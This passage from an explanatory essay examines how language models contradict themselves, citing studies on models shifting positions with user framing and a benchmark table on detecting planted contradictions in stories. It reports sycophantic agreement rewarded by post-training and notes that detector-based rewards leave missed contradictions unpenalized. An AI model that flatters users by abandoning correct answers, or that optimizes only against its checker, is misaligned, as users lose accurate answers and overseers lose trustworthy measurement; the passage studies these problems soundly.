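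Random sampling does not seem to be the cause. *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs* (2025) examined 1,180 conversations with models that could search the web, and found that they changed their position in response to small differences in how the user framed a question. Temperature had no significant effect on these changes. Models that drew on fewer sources changed position more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.43). Context length also matters in some settings. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a version of the benchmark for spoken conversation, self-coherence declined steadily as the context grew.

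These contradictions differ from those in the 2020 experiments. A model that agrees with the user about the e-reader may well be able to identify its earlier answer, but post-training has also rewarded agreement because people like it. Penalizing contradictory sentence pairs would not directly address that incentive. Rewarding the model for keeping to a correct answer might, if it did not also discourage the model from admitting real mistakes.

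### Avoiding contradictions and detecting them

A model that rarely contradicts itself may still be poor at noticing contradictions in a text. To write consistently, it only has to produce one acceptable next sentence at a time. But it may have to consider 11,175 pairs of sentences to find an unmarked contradiction in a 150-sentence story, as well as conflicts among three or more sentences.

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested detection separately. They took a fact from the first act of a story, had a model rewrite the story as if the fact were false, and joined the original first act to the rewritten later ones. Human annotators confirmed that the result contained a contradiction. Half of the 414 test stories had such an error and half were unaltered, so guessing gives 50 percent:

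| Reader | Stories averaging 731 words | Stories averaging 2,703 words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% |
| o1, medium reasoning effort | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 64% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 48% |
| People | 76% | not tested |

On the longer stories, even the best model was only 11 percentage points above chance. More reasoning did not reliably help, and o1 did slightly worse at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so we can infer little about current systems from the percentages. When people made mistakes, they mostly missed details, while the models more often flagged contradictions that weren't there, for example by treating a character's bluff as one.

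Ahuja and colleagues also ran their best detector on stories that models had retold. It flagged 14 percent of the original fairy tales, but between 27 and 53 percent of the modern adaptations, depending on the model that wrote them. For summaries, the lowest rate was 45 percent, compared with 31 percent for the originals. In one summary, a dragon falls asleep for a year and then chases a prince, because the model left out the scene in which his brothers wake him. The detector makes mistakes, so the differences between the rates are more informative than the rates themselves.

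Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of contradictory sentences, but a low probability does not show that a sentence is contradictory, because a change of subject or a rare word also lowers it. The training also does not teach a model to point out which two statements conflict.

When developers use a detector to supply a reward, training puts no direct pressure on the model to avoid contradictions the detector misses. The checker for long stories, for example, missed 45 percent of planted contradictions. After training, the same detector could find almost no contradictions even if the ones it misses were as common as before. Measuring whether those have become rarer requires a different detector, or readers who know where to look.
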